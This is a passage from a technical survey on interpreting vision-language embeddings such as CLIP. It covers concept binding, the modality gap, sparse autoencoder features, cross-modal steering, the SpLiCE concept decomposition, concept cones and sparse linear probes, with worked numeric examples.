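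Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They used artificial scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contained it, then tried to rebuild each scene's embedding as the sum of two object vectors. When they used a separate vector for each position an object could take, the sums explained 92% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings and 84% in its image embeddings. For untrained encoders, the figures were 69% and 53%, so some of the additivity comes from the architecture, but training increases it substantially.

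Uselis and colleagues also edited scene embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. The result matched the embedding of the intended scene in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Photographs and drawings of the same thing can look very different, so a direction that identifies a concept in one set of images may fail in another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) found that image encoders almost always represented concepts linearly within a set of visually similar images, but less consistently across sets. Encoders trained only to predict class labels had completely different directions for the same concept in different sets. CLIP-like models came closer to having one direction for each concept.

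### The modality gap

A modality is a kind of input, such as image or text. In CLIP and similar models, image embeddings lie in one narrow cone and text embeddings in another, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. A small example shows its effects. Suppose that the first two entries of a vector represent "cat" and "dog", the third is 2 for every image, and the fourth is 2 for every text:

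| Input | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 1 |
| Photograph of a dog | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 0.8 |
| "A cat" | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 0.2 |
| "A dog" | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 |

The cat photograph is much closer to the dog photograph than to its own caption. It is still closer to the right caption than to the wrong one, so CLIP can classify images well despite the gap. But a similarity of 0.2 between an image and a text is not comparable to one of 0.2 between two images. Bhalla and colleagues found the same pattern in real CLIP embeddings, where similarities were clearly positive within each modality and closer to zero across them.

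The gap also affects linear probes. If someone trains a probe with weight vector w on texts and applies it to images, the difference between the offsets adds w·(m − m′) to every score. This can put every image on the same side of the probe's threshold, although it doesn't change which image scores highest.

Researchers usually remove the offset by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding. In the example, the cat photograph and its caption both become (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). Subtracting one embedding from another of the same modality also removes the offset, so one can compare an image direction with a text direction even if the cones are far apart.

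In real models, centring only partly closes the gap between image and text embeddings. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found that the difference in averages accounts for most of the gap, but that removing it doesn't make the two distributions match. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training sometimes made models perform worse.

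Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues, who first described it in 2022, observed that untrained encoders already produce separate cones. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) recounts their finding that moving the cones closer together in a trained model increased the training loss. Others attribute the gap to mismatched training pairs, insufficient training, or images containing more information than their captions.

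### Features that fire for only one modality

If images and texts share concept directions, a sparse autoencoder trained on both should find features that are active for both. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) tested this on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 image and caption embeddings from each model.

They first checked whether the features were stable. They trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, starting from different random weights, and matched the features from different runs. The average cosine similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 features that accounted for about 99% of the total strength. Common features such as "red" and "two women" therefore appeared in every run, while rare ones such as "yaks" often did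 not.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features were active mainly in images or mainly in texts. For each feature, they divided its average strength in images by the sum of its average strengths in images and in texts. A shared feature would score about 0.5, but most scored close to 0 or 1, especially the strongest ones.

Not all these features simply represent "image" or "text". When the researchers used each feature's direction to classify embeddings by modality, many directions did little better than chance, so they were almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from texts. These measurements contradict one version of the abstract, which describes many features as close to the modality subspace. However, the strongest features often separated the modalities perfectly.

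A direction that barely separates images from texts can still produce a feature that is active for only one of them, because the autoencoder keeps only the largest strengths. For example, dot products with the direction might range from 0 to 0.4 for images and from 0.1 to 0.5 for texts. These ranges mostly overlap, so the direction is a poor classifier of images and texts. But if the autoencoder keeps only values above 0.4, the feature is active only for texts.

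To find image features and text features that work together, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the Bridge Score. For features i and j it is

Bᵢⱼ = average of (aᵢbⱼ) × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in an image, bⱼ is the strength of feature j in its caption, and the average is over matched pairs. The score is high if the two features are often active together and their vectors point in similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards has high scores with several text features for related descriptions.

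The formula is closely related to concept contributions. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, the scores for all pairs of features add up to the average dot product between the rebuilt embeddings of images and their captions, so each score is one pair's contribution to that average. A score does not show whether the pair helps to distinguish the right caption from a wrong one, because two very common features can contribute equally to both.

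Dhimoïla and colleagues showed that shared features are scarce partly because of the autoencoder. Since many dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings about equally well, they added a small reward for using the same features for an image and its caption. On CLIP, most features then became active for both images and text, while the variance explained fell only from 86% to 84%. On artificial data, the reward helped recover existing shared features without producing false ones.

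They then removed the remaining single-modality features, which almost closed the gap between the image and text distributions. They report that this did not harm performance, and their measure of lost retrieval accuracy was at most 0.02 for five of the six models. For the sixth, the CLIP model ViT-B/32, it was 0.125, probably because some of the features that looked specific to one modality still helped to match images with captions.

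*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces an autoencoder to choose the same features for an image and its text. This gives explanations a convenient single list of concepts for both. However, each modality has its own dictionary vectors, so a shared feature is not evidence of a shared direction.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

As with the sentences about an actor and a chef, a plain sum of concepts is the same for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere":

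red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, gives the general result that if a text embedding depends only on which words occur, two captions with the same words have the same embedding and therefore the same score for every image.

CLIP behaves much like this when it compares images with captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked it to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. They also trained linear probes to read the attribute of a given object, such as the colour of the cube, from image embeddings or text embeddings alone. The test scenes used combinations of object and attribute that the probes had not seen in training:

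| Dataset | Right caption chosen | Attribute read from image | Attribute read from text | Right caption after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

CLIP chose captions at close to the chance level of 50%, although each embedding contained the information needed to choose correctly. The probe scores should also be compared with about 50%, because a model that knew only which two colours were present could guess between them. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for texts, so a high score alone does not show that an encoder learned to link attributes to objects during training.

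The image probes and text probes had very different weights, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.20. This is direct evidence against fully shared directions, at least for combinations such as "red cube". Multiplying every text embedding by one matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, raised the similarities to between 0.65 and 0.78 and gave the accuracies in the last column. The gains were smaller on real photographs. In one test with swapped captions, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, but classification of single objects became slightly worse.

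Uselis and colleagues found where CLIP keeps the missing information. Sums of concept vectors explained 84% of the variance in text embeddings and 71% in image embeddings, about ten percentage points less than sums of object vectors. When the researchers subtracted the concept vectors from the text embeddings, a probe could no longer read individual concepts, but it still identified the objects 99% of the time. An embedding therefore contains something like

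red + cube + "red cube"

where the last vector is specific to the combination. An explanation that lists only "red" and "cube" puts this vector in the reconstruction error. The error can be small and still contain everything that distinguishes the two captions.

These extra vectors follow no simple rule in CLIP. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict the embeddings of scenes from their concepts. For objects that the networks had not seen, the predicted image embeddings identified the right object less than 20% of the time. Models that they trained from scratch on artificial scenes did better. When the training data included enough combinations of concepts, these models handled new combinations almost perfectly, and products of concept vectors described their embeddings well. Single-vector embeddings can therefore represent which attribute belongs to which object, though not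 as a plain sum of concept vectors.

Lo explains why ordinary training does little to teach CLIP which attributes belong to which objects. Ignoring how words are paired raises a model's loss only when a wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. If this occurs in one comparison in 10,000, linking attributes to objects can lower the average loss by at most about 0.00007, apart from a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. Among 18 text encoders that Lo measured, NegCLIP, whose training included swapped captions, separated them best relative to its theoretical limit.

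### Chat models that take images

A chat model that takes images usually combines an image encoder with a language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into vectors called image tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. The language model's activations may therefore represent the same concept at both image and text tokens.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. Linear probes on the average image-token activation identified the 1,000 ImageNet classes about as accurately as probes on dedicated image models. They also added the difference between two classes' mean activations to the image tokens. Across 50 random pairs of classes, this moved the model's descriptions towards the new class. For example, when they steered a photograph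 of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

Rajaram and colleagues tried to steer this model's descriptions with two directions from text, the difference between the output vectors for two class names and the difference between the activations for those names. Neither worked better than random vectors. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that images and text shared more features in deeper layers, but removing the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the output. Much of the sharing may therefore occur too late to influence how the model processes the image.

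Newer models give a different result. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) computed emotion directions in Qwen3-VL from texts and from photographs of faces. The text and image directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.24. Yet adding the text directions at image tokens raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of photographs and 4.77 on another, almost as much as adding the image directions did. Using text directions in place of image directions also worked in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. The effect was much larger than the overlap between the directions alone would produce, so later layers may respond to both. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the two modalities separately.

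Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested whether steering vectors transfer from text to images and from images to text. They used three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they averaged the differences between 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or between 100 pairs of edited images. They then added the vector from one modality while the model generated output in the other, and a language model judged whether the concept had changed.

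At UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% as much effect on images as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. Emotion transferred best. The direction for left and right failed almost everywhere, usually even within a single modality. In the other two models, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, mainly because the image vectors were weak. Concepts transferred better when their text and image vectors pointed in more similar directions.

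Some vectors had related effects in the other modality even when the concept did not literally exist there. A vector for formal language produced more formal clothes and rooms in images, and a vector for low image resolution made texts shorter and less certain. This is useful for control but complicates explanations, because the name of a text direction may not describe its effect on an image.

The failure in LLaVA-NeXT may be due to the model or to the vectors. Rajaram and colleagues used the names of specific classes, while the later studies used broader concepts and Zeng and colleagues averaged many contrasting examples. Both differences could matter, because a single word gives a noisy estimate of a direction. Findings about early layers also differ. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) generated images whose activations in a Gemma model matched those for a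 word such as "Jupiter". Images matched at layer 1 began to look like the concept. *iLens* (2026) found that a non-linear method could recover concepts that the linear methods it tested had missed in early image tokens.

### Speech

Speech models also have concept directions. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied recordings in 96 languages in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. The sounds "d" and "t" differ mainly in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" and adding the result to the vector for "p" gives "b". Changing the length of the added vector makes the sound more or less voiced.

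In *FLiP*, Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech and text share directions in SONAR, a model that embeds whole sentences. They trained a linear readout to list the words in an English sentence from its text embedding. It recovered 76% of the words from new text embeddings and 73% from speech embeddings, although it was trained only on text. These results agree much more closely than those of CLIP's image and text probes. SONAR's developers trained its speech encoder to reproduce the text embeddings, whereas CLIP is trained only to rank the right caption above the wrong ones.

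## Writing an image embedding as a short list of named concepts

CLIP's directions for a word and for pictures of the same thing match only partly, but well enough that one can describe a photograph as a sum of a few word vectors. SpLiCE, a method from 2024, does this with a vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases, and usually needs only 5 to 20 per image. Its lists keep much of the information that CLIP uses to classify images, and they revealed a stereotype in a popular dataset. However, they reconstruct the embedding poorly and often omit concepts plainly in the picture. Both problems depend partly on where the vocabulary comes from.

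### Where the list of concepts comes from

The analyst can define a concept by examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how. The researchers collected images that showed a concept, such as stripes, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish an image classifier's activations on those images from its activations on random ones. They call the linear classifier's weight vector a concept activation vector. In some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough. The method works at any layer of any image classifier and doesn't need a text encoder, but someone has to find examples of every concept.

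Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training many times, typically 500, with different random images for comparison. For each vector, they calculated the share of a class's images whose logit for that class would rise if the activation moved slightly in the vector's direction. They accepted the concept only if this share consistently differed from one half.

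A concept activation vector also captures whatever else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that these vectors can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. The difference between reading a concept and changing it, which mattered for true and false statements in language models, matters here too. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that a classifier's weights can point so far from the direction in which the concept changes the activation that the measured effect on the class is arbitrary.

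A language model can write the list of concepts without any images. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, used lists that GPT had written for earlier work, with 128 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Such a list contains what one would expect to see in pictures of each class, so it is likely to miss unexpected features, such as a watermark that appears only on pictures of horses. These are often the features an analyst most wants to find. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, reduced this problem by asking a model that accepts images to tag 18,211 training images, then filtering and merging the resulting 1,349 phrases into 256 concepts. However, the model was also told the name of each object, and it could make mistakes.

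Frequent words from captions are easy to collect and not tied to one task. They cover what people write about pictures, including brand names and clichés. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, took a vocabulary from ImageNet captions. The term "casio g" was often active for devices with digital displays, and "tokyo" was the strongest concept for rickshaws. They also used videos of human activities to compare how well concepts from different vocabularies predicted people's judgments of similarity. A list of 2,139 caption terms gave a correlation of 0.56. A list of 414 terms from GPT-5.4 gave 0.52, about the same as the 0.51 from a list of 700 caption terms.

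Finally, one can learn the features first and name them afterwards. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list, but the names are guesses. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619, so a feature gets a name even if none of the words fits.

### Why similarity scores are not amounts

The easiest way to compare an image with a list of concepts is to take the dot product of its embedding with each concept's vector. These similarity scores show which concepts the embedding resembles, but not how much of each it contains. Suppose "wolf" is v₁ = (1, 0), "husky" is v₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of a wolf has the embedding h = v₁. The scores are 1 for "wolf" and 0.8 for "husky". But h = 1v₁ + 0v₂, so the embedding contains no "husky" at all. "Husky" gets a high score only because its vector points in a similar direction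 to the vector for "wolf".

If h is a sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, the scores are

h·v₁ = c₁ + 0.8c₂

h·v₂ = 0.8c₁ + c₂

Each score therefore mixes both amounts, so using the scores as amounts counts the overlap twice. The rebuilt embedding would be 1v₁ + 0.8v₂ = (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), and a class with the weight vector (1, 0) would appear to get a logit of 1.64 instead of 1. The scores equal the amounts only if the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles.

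Scores can still be good inputs for a classifier. Panousis and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP's scores for the 4,505 ImageNet concepts and reached 77.9% accuracy. They then added a switch for each concept, which another linear layer turns on or off for each image. Accuracy rose to 79.3% with only 7% of the concepts switched on, though that is still more than 300 concepts per image. The switches only keep or remove CLIP's scores, so a concept that is in the picture but has a score of zero stays at zero even if its switch is on.

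### How SpLiCE describes an image

To find amounts instead of scores, one has to solve for all the concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues, who developed SpLiCE, do so in five steps:

1. Count the words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many versions of CLIP, after filtering out sexual and other unsafe content. Prune the terms so that no two have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and drop any phrase that is equally close to the average of its two words. Keep the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common phrases.
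2. Embed every term with CLIP's text encoder, subtract the average of these embeddings, and scale each result to length 1. This gives the concept vectors v₁, …, vₖ.
3. Embed the image, subtract the average embedding of a large set of photographs, and scale the result to length 1. This gives h.
4. Find the strengths c₁, …, cₖ, none of them negative, that minimise the expression below.
5. List the terms whose strengths are above zero.

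The expression is

‖h − (c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ)‖² + 2λ(c₁ + … + cₖ)

Statisticians call this a non-negative lasso. It resembles the training objective of a sparse autoencoder, but the dictionary is fixed and there is no encoder to train, so each image requires solving a new optimization problem. The method makes the two subtractions because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space.

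The penalty λ controls the length of the list. A concept stays at zero unless its dot product with what the other concepts leave unexplained is greater than λ. With λ = 0.25, the wolf photograph gets strengths of 0.75 for "wolf" and 0 for "husky". "Husky" stays at zero because "wolf" leaves (0.25, 0) unexplained, and the dot product of "husky" with that remainder is only 0.2. The penalty also shrinks the concepts it keeps, here reducing "wolf" from its true strength of 1 to 0.75. Bhalla and colleagues set λ to about 0.2 or 0.3 for most datasets, which leaves 5 to 20 concepts. When they rebuild the embedding, they rescale the sum to length 1. They cite research that found people understood explanations best when they had fewer than 32 concepts.

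They rule out negative strengths because most concepts have no opposite, so it is unclear what "minus tiger" would mean. Even antonyms do not have opposite vectors in CLIP. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, while opposite vectors would give −1. Putting "not" in front of a term barely changed its embedding, with an average similarity of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

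To use the strengths in an explanation of a classifier, one has to undo the centring. If x is the original embedding, m is the average image embedding and s is the length of x − m, then x = m + sh. For a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, the logit is therefore

w·x + b = s[c₁(w·v₁) + … + cₖ(w·vₖ) + w·e] + w·m + b

Each concept's contribution is its strength times w·vᵢ, as before, but multiplied by s.

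### The conditions for an exact description

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together would make such a description exact:

1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's embedding depends only on these concepts and not on other properties, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the choice between two synonyms.
3. The embedding is a linear function of the strengths of the concepts.
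4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

Their proof also requires the text embedding of a word to be the vector for the matching concept, so it depends on the choice of vocabulary. They don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The first condition is plausible for ordinary photographs. The third holds approximately, apart from the vectors that CLIP adds for combinations such as "red cube". The fourth fails because of the gap between image and text embeddings, and centring only partly corrects this.

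SpLiCE's output shows that the second condition fails too. One photograph's list includes "macro shot" and another's includes "blackandwhite bw". CLIP therefore represents at least some facts about the camera and the light, and the vocabulary has names for some of them.

### Accuracy and reconstruction

To test how much information the lists preserve, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt image embeddings from them and used these for zero-shot classification, in which the text embeddings of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" serve as the classifier, without any training on the dataset. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, the results were:

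| Dataset | Original embeddings | Rebuilt embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 concepts per image, equal to the number of dimensions in the embedding, accuracy on ImageNet was the same as CLIP's. ImageNet was harder with short lists, because one or two common words cannot name a "red-breasted merganser". Adding the class names to the vocabulary helped considerably.

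Peirone and colleagues found larger losses when they tested SpLiCE against their own method. ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% to 42.9%. When the model had to find an image's caption among many others, it ranked a correct one first for 51.9% of images with the original embeddings and 32.3% with the rebuilt ones.

The rebuilt embeddings were not very close to the originals. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the 15,000 terms with random vectors, the cosine similarity to the originals was often at least as high, although the random vectors did much worse at classification.

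They also changed one part of the method at a time to see which mattered. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, the similarity of the rebuilt embeddings to the originals, and how closely the listed concepts matched the words in human captions. Without centring, all three got worse. A vocabulary written by a language model significantly reduced both accuracy and similarity. Allowing negative strengths improved similarity slightly, but the lists matched the captions less well because the negative terms often named things that were not in the picture. A vocabulary of 10,000 words from a different set of captions worked almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION. With 5,000 words, accuracy fell but similarity stayed the same.

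### Finding a stereotype in CIFAR-100

Adding up the lists for all the images in a class gives a summary of what the class contains. CIFAR-100 is a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, two of which are "man" and "woman". When Bhalla and colleagues summarised these two, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for "woman". The only clothing terms among the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then looked at the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear or partly undressed.

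The audit needed no clothing labels and no prior guess about what to look for. Its results were also accurate for other classes. "Lilac flowers" ranked highly for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the butterfly photographs the researchers checked contained purple flowers. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the strengths of "convertible" and "yellow" roughly followed the real shares of convertibles and yellow cars from year to year.

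However, a concept can come from CLIP rather than the photographs. For the class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh strongest concept, although every picture showed a real person. Distinguishing this association from the one between women and swimwear requires looking at the images. The audit also describes only how CLIP represents the data. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100 may or may not use swimwear to recognise women, and finding out requires analysing that classifier's weights and performing an intervention.

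### Concepts that the list leaves out

Zhou and Gerych point out that SpLiCE can describe a photograph of a tiger as "tiger" and leave "animal" at zero. The arithmetic is the same as in the wolf and husky example. If "tiger" is (1, 0) and "animal" is (0.8, 0.6), the method again gives strengths of 0.75 and 0. Zero was right for "husky" because there was no husky in the picture, but it is wrong for "animal" because a tiger is an animal. The method can't distinguish the two cases because the numbers are the same in both.

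Zhou and Gerych measured how often this happens in photographs of everyday objects. They chose 174 concepts from SpLiCE's vocabulary, most of them broad properties, and had a multimodal model label every image for each concept. With λ = 0.25, SpLiCE gave an average of 13.5 terms per image. When an image contained a concept, SpLiCE gave that concept zero strength 92.7% of the time on average. For example, strawberries did not activate "fruit", and a stereo did not activate "electronic". 41 of the 174 concepts were not active in any test image that contained them.

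They also calculated how often an image with the concept would rank above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.536 for SpLiCE's strengths and 0.907 for similarity scores with directions that Zhou and Gerych had computed from labelled images. The similarity scores had an advantage, because they came from a stronger encoder and the directions were fitted to the same kind of labels. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it follows from what the two numbers measure. Similarity scores are better for detecting whether a concept is present, while strengths are better for dividing up a logit because they don't count the same evidence twice.

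A concept may be present even if its term is missing from a SpLiCE list, so analysts should group related terms before comparing images or classes. For example, Bhalla and colleagues combined "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" when they compared men and women. They also found that nouns dominate the lists, and suggested that "lemon" may replace "yellow" and "fruit".

### What the reconstruction error contains

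Bhalla and colleagues argue that the word list gives high accuracy but poor reconstruction of CLIP's embedding because it captures the meaning of the image and leaves out only "non-semantic" content, such as lighting. If they are right, an explanation could safely ignore the reconstruction error.

Zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence for this. The rebuilt embedding is a sum of text vectors, and the test compares it with other text vectors. If "dog" is on the list, the sum will be close to "A photo of a dog" whatever else is lost. The test shows only that the error is not needed to separate these classes. Finding the right caption requires more detail, and the rebuilt embeddings did much worse at it, so the error must contain some meaning. Bhalla and colleagues also tried dictionaries learned from images. With more than 30 concepts per image, these were slightly better than the word list at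 finding the photograph that matches a caption.

The rival explanation is that the vocabulary lacks concepts that CLIP uses. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the error in that case. Let the image embeddings be A = ZCᵀ, where the columns of C are the true concept vectors and Z contains their strengths in each image. If weighted sums of the vocabulary's vectors can get no closer to C than a distance δ, the total reconstruction error is at least σδ, where σ is the smallest singular value of Z. Roughly, σ measures how much the images vary in their least variable combination of concepts.

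The theorem is correct but probably doesn't apply to SpLiCE. It allows any number of terms, with positive or negative weights. Any given vector in a space of 512 dimensions is almost certainly a weighted sum of 15,000 different word vectors, so δ is zero. SpLiCE's error must then come from its requirements that the weights be few and nonnegative. A missing concept still matters under these requirements, because replacing it may take dozens of ill-fitting words.

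One concept that Zhao and colleagues learned from images, and picked at random, is a possible example. The descriptions that matched it best were of drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a set of screwdrivers. It seems to represent long, thin objects, for which there is no common word. Adding more words of the usual kind to the vocabulary would not supply this concept, which may be why doubling the vocabulary from 5,000 to 10,000 did not improve the reconstruction.

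Peirone and colleagues attribute the error to the different geometry of image and text embeddings, which would cause some error even with a complete vocabulary. Their method, GRACE, learns a single rotation that moves all the word vectors towards the image embeddings, and is designed to preserve the similarities between images rather than each individual embedding. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 48.0%, compared with 42.9% for SpLiCE and 61.9% for CLIP. These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet measured how much of the error each one accounts for. For a particular classifier, though, one can measure how much w·e contributes to the logit without knowing what e represents.

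### Negative weights and learned dictionaries

Learning the vectors from the images and allowing negative strengths gives a smaller error. Zhao and colleagues compute the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then rotate them so that each image has a few large strengths and many near zero. The directions are at right angles, so an image's score for a concept is also the amount of that concept in its embedding. With similar numbers of concepts, they report much better reconstruction than SpLiCE. This advantage comes entirely from choosing the main directions of variation, because the rotation does not affect the error. The rotation makes the concepts easier to name, since one direction mixed screws with knitwear before it was applied.

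A rotation can only help if the embeddings favour some directions over others. To test whether they do, Zhao and colleagues rotated each image's strengths at random and compared the results with the real ones. ImageNet photographs showed clear preferred directions, while images of random noise did not.

In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) optimise a rotation directly for short descriptions. Their method rotates an embedding, keeps the few entries with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rotates back. Training minimises the difference between the result and the original embedding. They name each axis after the word whose text embedding is closest to it. For a photograph of a dog, the list of names included "dog", "husky" and "wolf". In a user study, people preferred these lists to those from a sparse autoencoder.

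There cannot be more of these concepts than dimensions, so 512 axes replace 15,000 terms. The names also do not explain negative values. Kubaty and colleagues found that the closest word to one axis was "lure", and the images that activate it most do show fishing. An image with a large negative value on that axis has no lure in it, but the name does not indicate what the image has instead.

Zhou and Gerych instead change the embeddings. They estimate the effect of each of their 256 concepts while holding the others constant, then train small networks on top of the image and text encoders to make the resulting directions closer to perpendicular. The typical cosine similarity between two directions fell to 0.057, from 0.171 for directions computed from simple averages without this training. Matching images with captions worked as well as before, but the explanation then applies to the modified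 model rather than the original.

### Concept cones

The sums of a set of vectors with non-negative weights form a cone. For v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6), the cone contains every vector whose direction lies between the two. It contains (0.9, 0.3), which is 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂, but not (0, 1), which would require a negative weight on v₁. A dictionary limited to non-negative weights can therefore rebuild only the embeddings in its cone, however many terms it uses.

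In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) use a separate cone for each concept. For example, they learn several vectors for "animal" and allow them to be active only in images with that label. The animal part of an embedding can then differ in direction between a dog and a horse, whereas with a single vector it could differ only in size. Searching for images by one concept's part alone retrieved more relevant images than searching by the whole embedding, even for finer categories than those in the labels. The part's contribution to a logit is still one number, as it was for the circle of weekdays. The method needs labeled images, although CLIP's own classifications can sometimes replace the labels.

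Cones also make it possible to compare dictionaries from different sources. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, observe that sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts first and the class from those, both produce a cone. They therefore ask whether a learned cone contains the directions for the labelled concepts. Their first measure, coverage, is the share of these directions' squared length that a few learned features can rebuild with non-negative weights. The second is how well a linear function of the learned features' strengths predicts the strengths of the labelled concepts, measured by R². They compared trained autoencoders with random, untrained ones:

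| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The random dictionaries had much higher coverage than the trained ones. Their vectors point in all directions, so some combination of them comes close to almost any target, whereas trained vectors concentrate where the data are. In SpLiCE, too, random vectors rebuilt the embeddings as well as words did. R² was higher for the trained autoencoders, but a random one reached 0.85 on the bird photographs, so R² should also be compared with a random baseline.

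Rocchi and colleagues found that autoencoders with about twice as many features as dimensions best balanced their measures. They treat the labelled concepts as only a partial reference, because people chose them and may have left out others that the network uses. A learned feature with no labelled counterpart may therefore be an error or a concept missing from the list.

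## Fitting a sparse linear probe and reading its weights

A list of concept strengths describes an image or text, but it does not show which of those concepts affect a classification. A sparse linear probe narrows them down by giving most concepts a weight of zero. If the analyst trained the probe to predict the true labels, the remaining weights explain the probe's own decisions and not those of the original classifier. When concepts are correlated, the probe can select different ones each time it is fitted. Even with stable weights, the concept that contributes most to a class's logit may have little to do with why that class scored highest.

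### Three uses of a sparse probe

Researchers fit sparse probes for three purposes:

| Purpose | Inputs | Trained to predict | What the weights explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a concept | Entries of an activation | Whether the concept is present | Which entries carry information about the concept |
| Replacing a decision layer | Entries of the final activation, or concept strengths | The true class | The new classifier |
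| Imitating a classifier | Concept strengths | The classifier's own logits or predictions | The original classifier, as far as the imitation matches it |

A sparse probe trained on the true labels can agree with a classifier on most inputs and still explain it wrongly. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of wolves and 100 of huskies. Every wolf has a long muzzle and no husky does, while 90 of the wolves and 10 of the huskies are standing on snow. A classifier that responds only to snow labels 90% of the photographs correctly. A probe trained on the true labels will put its weight on "long muzzle", because that predicts the labels perfectly. It agrees with the classifier on 90% of the photographs, but someone reading its weights would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores snow. A probe trained on the classifier's predictions will put its weight on "snow" and agree with the classifier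 on every photograph.

Two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree often. If one is right on 74% of images and the other on 72%, they might both be right on as few as 46%. An analyst who wants to explain the original layer with a replacement therefore has to measure how often the two agree.

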